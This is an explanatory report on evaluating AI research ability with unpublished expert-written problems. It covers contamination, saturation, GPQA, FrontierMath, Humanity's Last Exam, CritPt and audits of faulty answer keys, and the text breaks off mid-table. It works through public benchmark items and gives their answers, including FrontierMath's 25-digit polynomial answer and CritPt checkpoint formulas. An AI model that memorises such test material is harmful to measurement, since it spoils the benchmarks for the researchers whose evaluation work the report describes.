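# Testing AI research ability with unpublished problems written by experts

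## What commissioned problems are and why they are needed

A commissioned problem is a question that a mathematician or scientist writes, or takes from unpublished work, for testing AI systems. Its author knows the answer, and neither the question nor the answer has been made public. Several groups have gathered such problems since 2024. The best-known collections are FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI; Humanity's Last Exam, a broader set of academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI; and *First Proof* (2026), a set of ten research questions from Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues.

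Commissioned problems address a weakness in benchmarks, the usual way of measuring AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to each model and compare the percentage each gets right. The comparison works if the models haven't seen the tasks before. However, language models learn from text gathered largely from the web, and many can search the web while they work, so they may have already seen published tasks or be able to look them up.

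### Contamination and saturation

A test is contaminated when the problem, its answer or a close equivalent was available to the model in training or through search. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence of this. The researchers gave base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, learning to continue text, a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, continued with more problems from the same test and their reference solutions, none of which were in the input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, an older programming test, in this way, including a misspelling of "example" in the original.

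The researchers then recomputed the scores with zero marks for every leaked item. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. Giving zero marks is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway. But the method counts only complete matches with the original text, so it would miss a model that had learned from a paraphrase of the test.

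Saturation, a separate problem from contamination, occurs when the best systems score so high that a test no longer distinguishes between them. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported on 52 benchmarks. At least one model had passed 80% on 27 of them, and most of the remaining 25 had come out only that year. How much of this was due to better reasoning and how much to contamination cannot be determined from the published scores. A leaked test will also saturate early, so saturation and contamination are hard for outsiders to tell apart.

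### Why old exams and published theorems will not do

A correct answer earns the same mark whether it comes from reasoning, memory or a web page. This is a problem with old exams, for example, because websites for students reprint them with the answers. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed an AI agent step by step as it searched the web for help with medical questions. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent found a page containing the answer. Its score on the whole set was 72.5% without search and 87.3% with it. Some of that gain must be legitimate, since doctors also do better when they look things up, but the overall scores don't show how much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate that finding published answers inflated scores by at most 4%, with the largest effect on biology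 and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

A model can even use memory to pass tests that it could not pass by reasoning. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults whose repairs are public. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model OpenAI probed could reproduce the original repair, or the exact wording of the task, for at least some items. One task had hidden tests that could be passed only by using a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not require. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later release of the software had introduced that parameter. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked for more privately written tests.

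Published theorems have the same defect, and problems listed as "open" may have it too. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues the hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that the model had found existing papers containing the solutions, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the list moved from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of those had been solved years before.

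For Abouzaid and colleagues, the ideal test question is one that arose in a mathematician's own research, that the mathematician has since solved, and whose solution is not yet online. The key idea for solving such a question may still be in the published literature. Tamara Kolda, one of the group, contributed a question about computing with large, incomplete tables of data. The best AI answer gave a faster method than Kolda's own, but Kolda then found the answer's main idea in an older paper. Finding a published idea that solves a new problem is useful work that mathematicians do every day, but it is a different ability from inventing the idea.

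### GPQA, from 2023 to 2026

Modern tests of this kind began with GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), which David Rein and colleagues released in late 2023. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks what difference in energy would let a physicist tell them apart. Searching for the question's wording doesn't help much. The solver has to know that the energy of a state with lifetime τ is uncertain by roughly ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, then calculate the larger uncertainty and compare it with the options.

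Checking the questions took more steps than writing them. A specialist wrote each question, and a second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and gave comments. The writer revised the question once, and a third specialist tried to answer the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried to answer it with unrestricted web access. The whole effort cost about $120,000.

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that specialists agreed with the answer key 65% of the time. Non-specialists averaged more than half an hour per question and scored 34%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. GPT-4, the strongest public model of the time, scored 39%.

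When a specialist disagrees with the answer key, either may be wrong. In about a quarter of the disagreements, the specialists recognised a slip of their own. Counting these as agreement raises the rate from 65% to 74% and leaves up to 26% of the questions in doubt. For this reason, most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that most outsiders got wrong and on which the specialists agreed with the key, apart from clear slips.

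By September 2026 the best result on this subset was 95.45%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to *GPQA Diamond* (2026) by the testing company Vals AI. The third-placed model was 0.75 points behind, or about one and a half questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. The questions have been public for three years, so models may have recalled some of the answers. In one study, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 34.6% of the main set with answers, but the three other base models recited none of it. This is evidence against recitation as the general explanation for high scores, but not against subtler kinds of exposure.

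Even people who build benchmarks disagree about what a score of 95% means. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham interprets such a score as showing only that a model can solve self-contained, graduate-level science questions, not how much that helps a working scientist. Tom Adamczewski admits to having expected more. If Adamczewski had been told in 2020 that models would reach even 50% on such questions, the prediction would have been for far larger effects on the economy than followed. Burnham's reading seems safer, and it applies to every test in the following chapters.

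### The life of a commissioned problem

GPQA's questions were commissioned problems until their release. Later projects have kept its process of writing and then reviewing questions, and put much more work into the steps after review.

Suitable problems take a long time to write. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might pose and settle only a few a year. They also needed questions with proofs of about five pages or less, because of the limits of the models then available. Once a problem is written, another expert checks it for ambiguity and checks the answer key for errors, ideally by solving the problem without seeing the key.

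The next step is to test the problems on AI models. The First Proof group tested about 20 questions and kept ten. They kept a question only if no model found an earlier published answer that they had missed, and only if the models could restate the problem correctly from a one-page statement. Other projects apply a difficulty filter at this stage, keeping a problem only if chosen models fail to solve it. This guarantees that those models start with low scores, so a low score at launch is partly a result of the design.

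Testing a commercial model also puts the problem's secrecy at risk, because the tester has to send the question to the company that runs the model. The First Proof group turned off the setting that lets companies train on conversations, but Google still kept the text for three days and OpenAI kept it for 30. The group posted its own solutions online in encrypted form, which fixed their content in advance without revealing it.

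Testers then give the problems to models, mark the answers, and eventually retire the problems. Publishing a problem lets everybody examine it but ends its use as an unseen question. A private set can stay in use longer, until it leaks or the best models solve nearly all of it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months.

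### One attempt or many

In a one-shot test, the system gets the problem once and returns one answer, with no further human input. Abouzaid and colleagues used this format in the preliminary tests they described when they released their questions. They expected that some back-and-forth with the models would have produced better answers, but they avoided it, along with repeat runs, to follow a clear protocol.

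"One shot" limits the human's input, but the answer may still come from a harness, which is software that calls one or more AI models many times to plan, solve and check. The setup can change scores a lot. Wang and colleagues cite results on Humanity's Last Exam in which Grok 4, a model from xAI, scored 25.4% alone, 38.6% with web access, and 44.4% in its "Heavy" version, which runs several agents in parallel. Reporting that "Grok 4" scored 44% would be true in a sense, but it would mislead anyone who compared that score with another model's score working alone. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* argues more broadly that choices at every stage of a test run can change the score.

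Repeated attempts raise scores too. Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 10, this comes to about 65%. A model that fails nine attempts in ten on one kind of problem can thus appear to solve most such problems if the tester counts the best of ten attempts. Real attempts by one model share the same weaknesses, so the gain from repeated attempts is usually smaller.

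Somebody also has to pick out the right attempt. This is trivial with an answer key, but a researcher working on a new problem has no key. On Joe Kileel's question in First Proof, about algebraic relations among certain arrays of numbers, one run gave an essentially correct construction, while other runs claimed that no such relations exist. A reader who did not know the answer would have had to judge between contradictory arguments, each several pages long. A best-of-many score therefore measures what a model can sometimes produce, while a single-attempt score comes closer to measuring how far a user can rely on it.

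### Which part of research the problems test

Research involves choosing a question, developing the concepts needed to state it, solving the resulting well-posed problem, checking the result, and explaining it to others. Commissioned problems mostly test the solving stage. Abouzaid and colleagues say this explicitly and give the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old question about three-dimensional shapes. Before Grigori Perelman could prove it, William Thurston had to find a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a new kind of equation describing how they change.

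The bias comes from the format. A problem can be marked only if it has a precise statement and a known answer, so the expert has already chosen the question and found the concepts before a model sees it. Most of the First Proof questions were lemmas (intermediate steps) taken from longer works, and the group notes that recognising such a lemma as the crucial step itself takes significant effort.

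The test also covers checking and explaining when the answer is a full proof. Martin Hairer, who supplied a question from mathematical physics, had once posted a very rough sketch of the argument on his homepage. One AI answer reached the right conclusion but cited the sketch as if it were a detailed proof, so no journal would have accepted it as a paper.

### Three forms of answer

Classic reasoning tests used text-only questions that were easy to mark and took an expert a few hours to solve. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this design obsolete and recommends giving up at least one of these features. For commissioned problems, ease of marking depends largely on the answer format.

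A short answer is a number or formula that a computer compares with the answer key. Marking costs almost nothing, so testers can run many models many times. But a faulty argument or a lucky guess can also produce the right value. Several First Proof questions ask whether a statement is true, and guessing would get about half of those right if a bare "yes" or "no" were enough.

Asking for a written proof closes that gap but requires human labour. Two correct proofs may have little in common, so a specialist has to read the argument instead of comparing it with an answer key. The specialist may judge the proof as a referee would for a research journal, or may follow a rubric, a list of separately scored items. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, the official judges marked Google's AI solutions anonymously by the same process as the students' papers.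 Research proofs are harder to read. Mohammed Abouzaid had to read carefully to find the error in one AI proof about smoothing a surface made of flat faces, which relied on choosing regions around the edges and regions around the corners that never overlap. Some projects instead use a model judge, an AI model that marks another model's answer. This is much cheaper, but the judge's marking also needs to be checked.

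A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, in which a computer can verify every step, which rules out gaps of the kind Abouzaid found. However, the problem must also be stated formally, and in many areas of current research nobody has yet written the necessary definitions. The computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so someone who knows the field still has to check that the formal version matches the question the problem's author had in mind.

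## Short-answer problem sets written by experts

Three well-known collections of short-answer problems are FrontierMath in mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam across academic subjects, and CritPt in physics. Because scoring depends only on the final answer, the designers looked for questions that a solver is unlikely to answer correctly without doing the intended work.

### How Epoch AI built FrontierMath

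*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the collection in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, including professors, people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. OpenAI funded the collection and owns the 300 questions it commissioned.

Each problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula. It also had to be "guessproof", meaning that someone who hadn't done the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. In practice, this requires answers that are large numbers or complicated objects. Even a very hard problem would break the rule if its answer were 0 or 1.

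Other mathematicians then checked the problems for wrong answers, ambiguous wording, and shortcuts that would let a solver skip the mathematics, and rated their difficulty. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one in 20 problems, but a much larger review in 2026 led Epoch AI to correct or remove 42% of the collection.

Two Fields medallists looked at some of the research-level problems before the launch. Terence Tao thought that, in the near term, the only way to solve them without an expert in the area would be for a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, to work with an AI model and algebra software. Timothy Gowers saw problems from unfamiliar areas and had no idea how to solve them. None of the six models that Epoch AI tested at launch solved more than 2% of the collection.

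Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4, which was added later, as research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version has 295 problems in the lower tiers and 43 in Tier 4, which had 50 before the review. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Twelve of the 338 problems are public, and Epoch AI normally reports scores on the others.

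### A public problem, worked through

One of the public problems concerns a polynomial *p*(*x*) of degree 19, meaning its highest power of *x* is *x*^19. The equation *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) describes a curve. The line *x* = *y* is always one piece of this curve, since equal inputs give equal outputs, and the curve may have other pieces. For example, *x*² = *y*² holds on two lines, *x* = *y* and *x* = −*y*. For most polynomials of degree 19, everything apart from the line *x* = *y* forms a single piece.

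The solver has to find a polynomial *p* of degree 19 whose curve has at least three pieces, not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must also have real coefficients and only odd powers of *x*, with a coefficient of 1 for *x*^19 and −19 for *x*. These conditions determine it uniquely, and the answer is *p*(19).

An obvious candidate is *x*^19 itself. If *x* and *y* may be complex numbers, as they may here, *x*^19 = *y*^19 splits into 19 pieces. But these are all straight lines, so *x*^19 doesn't qualify. A better candidate comes from the Chebyshev polynomials, a family that many mathematics students meet. After rescaling, the one of degree 19 satisfies

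*p*(*t* + 1/*t*) = *t*^19 + 1/*t*^19.

For any complex number ζ with ζ^19 = 1, replacing *t* by ζ*t* changes neither *t*^19 nor 1/*t*^19. So the points with *x* = *t* + 1/*t* and *y* = ζ*t* + 1/(ζ*t*) satisfy *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*), and they trace out one piece of the curve as *t* varies. Of the 19 choices of ζ, ζ = 1 gives the line *x* = *y*. The other 18 give nine curved pieces, because ζ and 1/ζ produce the same one. The curve therefore has ten pieces, and this polynomial meets the other conditions too.

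If *t* + 1/*t* = 19 and *a*ₙ = *t*ⁿ + 1/*t*ⁿ, then *p*(19) = *a*₁₉. Multiplying *a*ₙ by 19 gives *a*ₙ₊₁ + *a*ₙ₋₁, so each term is 19 times the previous one minus the one before that. Starting from *a*₀, the sequence begins 2, 19, 359, 6,802, and *a*₁₉ is 1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179.

This argument shows that the Chebyshev polynomial works, but not that it is the only one that does. Proving that takes deeper mathematics. For a general value of *c*, the equation *p*(*x*) = *c* has 19 solutions, and a group of symmetries shuffles them. Because 19 is prime, a theorem of William Burnside leaves two possibilities. Either the group can move any two solutions to the positions of any other two, in which case the curve has only two pieces, or the group has a much simpler structure. The simpler structure occurs only for *x*^19, the Chebyshev polynomial, and versions of these with the variables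 shifted or rescaled. Nobody will guess the 25-digit answer, but a solver who happens to think of Chebyshev polynomials can skip this proof and still get full marks.

### A test run, step by step

At the start of a run, Epoch AI gives the model the problem, the required type of answer (such as a whole number) and a tool that runs Python code. The model can reason in words, write a program, read the result and try again, as often as its budget allows. Each program may run for up to 30 seconds. The tool keeps nothing between calls, so the model has to define its variables again each time, and it receives only what its program prints. Programs can use standard mathematical software, including SymPy, a Python library for algebra.

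The budget is one million tokens (short chunks of text), counting both what a model reads and what it writes. Once the model has used 660,000 tokens, its next message must be a submission. If it reaches one million without submitting, the run ends and it scores zero.

A submission is a Python function called `answer`, which takes no input and returns the final answer. For the polynomial problem it could be:

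```python
def answer():
    a, b = 2, 19
    for _ in range(18):
        a, b = b, 19*b - a
    return b
```

Epoch AI's software runs the function and checks the result. This lets a model submit an exact formula or matrix, which a program might misread if it were written as ordinary text. The function must finish within 30 seconds, so a model can't submit a huge search for the marking computer to carry out. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. Epoch AI asks the model to explain its reasoning before it submits, but gives no marks for the explanation.

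### Humanity's Last Exam

While Epoch AI worked with a fairly small group of mathematicians, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI invited questions from academics everywhere. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper. The final exam has 2,500 questions, so co-authorship was the only reward for about four in five of them.

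A question had to pass a difficulty filter based on several leading models before it went to human reviewers. A multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then gave each question one to three reviews and suggested improvements. In a second round, organisers and reviewers picked the final set from the questions rated good or outstanding in the first. The rules excluded open-ended questions, matters of opinion, and anything related to weapons of mass destruction. Each question came with a written solution.

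The resulting question set covers more than a hundred subjects. One question describes a small oval bone near a hummingbird's tail and asks how many paired tendons it supports. Another gives a verse of Psalm 104 in Hebrew and asks which syllables end in a consonant sound, according to recent research on a medieval tradition of pronunciation. Such questions test specialised knowledge at least as much as reasoning. The organisers later released a revised set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes as half knowledge and half reasoning.

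About a quarter of the original questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short exact answer. The model writes its reasoning, a final answer, and its confidence as a percentage. A model judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, then compares the final answer with the answer key. A judge is useful because the same answer can be written in several forms, such as a fraction or a decimal.

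At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The best result was o3-mini's 13.4% on the questions without images. The models were also badly overconfident. Phan and colleagues found that the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy was at least 73 percentage points for every model.

The difficulty filter accounts for part of these low scores, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge, but it doesn't push scores to zero. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly three times in ten. The question has a 70% chance of staying in the set after one test on that model. If it stays, the model still has a 30% chance of answering it correctly on a retest. A model can therefore score above zero on questions it "failed" without having improved, and Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

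They also thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed scores of 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both with tools. Because the 2,500 questions are public, the organisers keep a private holdout set. A model that did much better on the public questions than on the private ones would probably owe part of its public score to having seen those questions before.

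### CritPt: research exercises in physics

CritPt, pronounced "critical point", is closer to a researcher's daily work. More than 50 physicists at 30 institutions, from senior doctoral students to professors, wrote problems based on their own research. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares the problems to warm-up exercises that a supervisor might give a new graduate student. CritPt has 71 full problems, called "challenges", and 190 smaller "checkpoints", most of which cover a single step or a simpler version of a challenge.

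Some problems change the assumptions of a published result, and the solver has to work out what follows. Others require applying a known method to a new system, or doing a difficult intermediate calculation that a paper left out. The last kind is clever because researchers do such calculations routinely but rarely publish them, even later.

A CritPt challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work on average. The writer and the project's coordinators usually revised it at least three times, and up to ten times in complex cases. Researchers in neighbouring fields then reviewed it, and other physicists checked the algebra. The coordinators studied models' answers to find loopholes and ambiguities, but they tried not to pick problems just because a particular model failed them. Low scores on CritPt at launch are therefore better evidence of real difficulty than low scores on Humanity's Last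 Exam. The writers may still have favoured problems that models failed, since they could try their ideas on leading models.

#### The public example

The one public challenge is about detecting errors in a quantum computer. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are easily disturbed. The challenge uses a code that spreads the information of two qubits over four. Checks on the four qubits can reveal many errors, but can't repair them.

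The first checkpoint concerns a circuit with two error-prone gates, each linking a different pair of the four qubits. After each gate, an error occurs with probability *p* and is equally likely to be any of 15 types. The solver has to find the fidelity of the final state, which in this case is the probability that the qubits end up as intended. Three of the 15 types leave the linked pair unchanged, so the probability of a damaging error after each gate is 12*p*/15, and the correct answer is (1 − 12*p*/15)². A solver who overlooks this might answer (1 − *p*)², the probability that no errors occur.

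In the second checkpoint, the user discards every run in which the checks reveal an error. The 12 harmful types damage a pair in three different ways, with four types for each way, so each kind of damage has probability 4*p*/15. The checks miss the damage only if both pairs suffer the same kind, and the probability of this is

3 × (4*p*/15)² = 16*p*²/75.

Adding 16*p*²/75 to the probability that neither pair suffers damage gives the share of runs that the user keeps, 1 − 8*p*/5 + 64*p*²/75. Dividing 16*p*²/75 by this share gives the error rate among those runs. If *p* is 1%, the circuit goes wrong in about 1.6% of all runs but in about 0.002% of those the user keeps.

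The full challenge uses a fifth qubit and five gates. Its answer is a ratio of two polynomials of degree five, with coefficients such as 32768/253125. A solver who overlooked one kind of harmless error would get the coefficients wrong.

#### Marking and scores

Zhu and colleagues let a model solve each problem in its own way and then ask it to copy the final answer into a code template. A program marks the answer by comparing numbers within a margin that the problem's writer chose, using algebra software to check whether two formulas are equivalent, or running submitted functions on test cases. If an answer has several parts, all of them must be right.

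The answers to 70 challenges are secret, but anyone can submit a model's answers to a public server. The server accepts only complete sets of 70 answers, up to ten a day from each account, and returns only the overall accuracy. This makes it hard to discover individual answers by trial and error.

The best model at launch was GPT-5 with "high" reasoning. The table shows its average accuracy over five runs. It answered the checkpoints in sequence, using either its own earlier answers or the correct ones.

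| GPT-5 (high) | Full challenges | Checkpoints, own earlier answers | Checkpoints, correct earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 5.7% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Python | 10.6% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| Python and web search | 12.6% | 21.4% | 24.5% |

Web search added only two points on the full challenges, which suggests that the answers were hard to find online. Giving GPT-5 the correct answers to earlier steps also helped only a little, so carried-over mistakes were a minor cause of its failures. It still failed most individual steps. No other model scored above 2% on the full challenges.

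Zhu and colleagues expected CritPt to remain difficult for new models for a substantial time. Soon after the launch, The Decoder reported a score of 9.1% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* describes a harness that raised the Chinese model Kimi K2.6's score from 8% to 21.4%. By late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* with 35.7%, without a harness.

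Even that figure may understate what current models can do. The physicists have since corrected errors and unclear statements in a second version of CritPt. Artificial Analysis gives models a Python tool and up to 50 turns for this version. When it came out, seven leading models solved 30 of the 70 challenges in all five attempts, and Artificial Analysis now uses the other 40 as a "hard subset". Better wording and better tools make the new version easier, so comparing its scores with the old ones would exaggerate the models' progress.

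### Right answers without proofs

The main objection to all three tests is that a solver can reach a correct answer without a correct argument. A solver can work out small cases and spot a pattern, estimate a number by brute force, or rely on an unproved statement that happens to be true. The polynomial problem has the further weakness of implying that there is exactly one answer, so a solver can stop at the first polynomial that meets the conditions. A mathematician with a new question doesn't know in advance that the answer is unique.

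Asking for more digits rules out some of these shortcuts. Another public FrontierMath problem concerns the remainders when powers of 2 and powers of 3 are divided by a prime number. Each sequence of remainders eventually repeats, and the problem is essentially to find the share of primes for which the powers of 2 take longer to repeat than the powers of 3. A program could estimate this share by testing many primes, but the error after testing *N* primes is roughly 0.5/√*N*, and the answer has to be correct to six decimal places. That would take hundreds of billions of primes, far too many for a series of 30-second Python runs, so the solver needs a formula. A model could still derive the formula from plausible assumptions about prime numbers without proving them.

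Contributors to FrontierMath differ on how well the guessproof rule worked. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who wrote problems for the collection, has admitted that he did not fully take in the requirement. The contributor who wrote the prime-number problem treated it as a critical constraint, but thinks the problems vary greatly in how easy they are to guess. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician on the project, has given some evidence that the rule worked. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini had solved about 32% of FrontierMath with a Python tool. Glazer read the model's very long reasoning from a high-scoring run and found that it was fairly good at catching its own mistakes and backtracking until it reached an approach it was confident in. This is very different from blind guessing, although the model's confidence in an approach does not prove that the approach works.

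The same model did much worse on proofs. When people tried the public version on problems from school competitions, it often failed to produce a valid proof, even for problems that a strong 14-year-old could solve. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than the public version could. But it suggests that short-answer scores were a poor guide to skill at proofs, at least for models of that time.

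Luck alone can't explain the best recent results. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of its 41 private problems. If random guesses had a 1% chance of being right, a model that only guessed would be expected to solve fewer than one. Educated guesses could still explain some of the correct answers, but they can require real mathematics, such as recognising the right family of polynomials. Mathematicians also tend to find an answer before they can prove it. The score is strong evidence that the model can find correct answers to very hard questions, but much weaker evidence that it could prove them.

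The answers in Humanity's Last Exam are easier to guess. The answer to the hummingbird question is a small whole number, and a model that guesses at random has a one-in-five chance of getting a five-option question right. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged the question's writer to change it, for instance by adding options. This makes a lucky guess less likely, but it helps only with the models that the writer tested.

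In physics, very different systems often produce the same simple values, such as 0, 1/2 or π, so a model could get these right without analysing the system. For CritPt, Zhu and colleagues therefore asked for quantities that depend on the details of the system. In the few cases where a yes-or-no question was unavoidable, they asked several related ones and gave credit only if all the answers were right.

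The objection also matters less in physics than in pure mathematics, where the proof is usually the main product. A physicist who wants to know an error rate can often use a correct formula without a formal proof, and can check it against a simulation or an experiment.

Short answers can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that finds the right idea but drops a minus sign scores zero, the same as one that made no progress. Python tools prevent some of these errors, which may partly explain why GPT-5's score on CritPt nearly doubled once it could run code.

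## Audits of the questions and answer keys

A correct answer scores zero if the answer key is wrong. Since 2025, several groups have checked Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath for such errors. They found faults in 18% to 42% of the questions, depending on the audit.

### Wrong answers in chemistry and biology

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. It then had specialists in both subjects examine the text-only questions with help from its own AI tools. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answer key for 29% of these questions (±3.7 percentage points).

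The exam's organisers responded with their own review, which also covered health questions. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the key on about 18% of questions. Much of the gap with FutureHouse's figure comes from the rule for counting a question as faulty. When the organisers counted every question on which even one expert dissented, their figure rose to 25%, just below FutureHouse's range. The remaining difference could come from the choice of questions, or from FutureHouse looking for conflicts with published papers instead of counting experts' votes.

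Neither rule is clearly better. A lone dissenter may be mistaken. GPQA's specialists admitted they were wrong in about a quarter of their disagreements with the key. But sometimes only one reviewer knows the topic well enough to see an error, and a rule that requires more than one dissenter will miss it. Under either rule, the error rate in these subjects was high enough to matter.

### One faulty question in full

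One question is about how long a pharmacist may use the contents of a single-dose ampule (a small sealed glass container that the user snaps open) after opening it in a sterile environment. The answer in the key is one hour. The question's writer cited the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for preparing sterile drugs, and rejected the answer "immediately" as merely best practice.

FutureHouse read the standard differently. The one-hour limit appeared to apply only to single-dose vials, while the contents of an ampule had to be used at once. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found a likely source of the confusion in a presentation on a California government website, where one slide is easy to misread as allowing an hour for ampules. AI research tools that find this slide often repeat the exam's answer.

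A model would therefore lose the mark for reading the standard correctly and get it for relying on the slide. The mistake would also have helped the question pass the difficulty filter, since a model that answered "immediately" would have counted as failing. FutureHouse attributes many of the errors it found to the incentive to write questions that models fail.

### Why a difficulty filter collects errors

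When organisers keep only the questions that models fail, the share with wrong answer keys can rise sharply. Suppose writers submit 100 questions, and five of them have wrong keys. If models solve 80% of the 95 sound questions, 19 sound ones remain. If the models never match a wrong key, all five faulty questions remain too. The final set has 24 questions, and 21% of them have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the submissions.

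| Sound questions that models solve | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 50% | 47.5 | 5 | 10% |
| 80% | 19 | 5 | 21% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 5 | 51% |

In general, if a share *e* of the submissions have wrong keys and models solve a share *s* of the sound ones, the faulty share of the final set is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)).

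The better the models used for filtering, the larger this share becomes.

The calculation assumes that models never match a wrong key, that wrong keys are equally common among easy and hard questions, and that nobody removes faulty questions afterwards. Models sometimes make the same mistake as a question's writer. If they matched one wrong key in five, the faulty share in the 80% case would fall from 21% to 17%. Good reviewers would lower it further. But writers probably make more mistakes on hard questions, which would raise it.

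The numbers for Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation. Roughly 19% of the contributors' attempts passed the filter. If every question with a wrong key passed, and reviewers later removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate, wrong keys in only about 5% of the attempts would produce a final error rate of 29%, and wrong keys in about 3% would produce a rate of 18%. This estimate is rough because writers could try several versions of the same question, but it means that fairly careful writers could still have produced a set with many errors.

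Wrong keys also lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. If a share *r* of the final questions have wrong keys, a model that answers every question correctly scores 1 − *r*, or 79% when *r* is 21%. A model that solves a share *a* of the sound questions, and matches no wrong keys, scores *a*(1 − *r*). With *r* still at 21%, the errors lower its score by about 2 points when *a* is 10% and by about 19 points when *a* is 90%. Errors that hardly matter when a test is new can therefore make progress seem to stop once models improve. A score well above 1 − *r* would be suspicious, because the model would have to be reproducing wrong answers.

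### Repairing Humanity's Last Exam

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to check and repair the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Outside specialists judged the question, answer and worked solution separately for each of the 2,500 items. Several leading models also attempted each item eight times, and Alibaba's own experts examined cases where the models and the specialists disagreed sharply. Only 668 items passed unchanged.

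Two independent teams of experts then proposed repairs for the faulty items, and Alibaba's experts chose between the proposals or combined them. They were allowed to correct an item but not to change what it was meant to test. They repaired 1,143 items and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the uncertain items came from engineering, the humanities and the social sciences, where the experts could not confidently establish a correct answer.

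Many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, so not all of those items had wrong keys. The score gains give a better estimate of how many items had a changed question or answer. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on those items and 9.95 points on all the text-only items. If nothing else changed, the altered items made up 9.95/38.0, or about 26%, of the text-only items. Most of the other models' scores give nearly the same result. This is close to the 25% and 29% found for chemistry and biology, although it covers all subjects.

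Zhai and colleagues sorted the faults into 19 types: five in the question, four in the answer and ten in the worked solution. Most answer faults were incorrect answers, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. Faults in the questions varied more by subject. In computer science, 95% were errors of notation or terminology that distorted the meaning. The most common question fault was ambiguous or contradictory wording in physics, and a false statement of fact in biology and medicine.

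The table shows scores on the text-only items, averaged over five attempts.

| Model | All items, original | All items, repaired | Altered items, original | Altered items, repaired |
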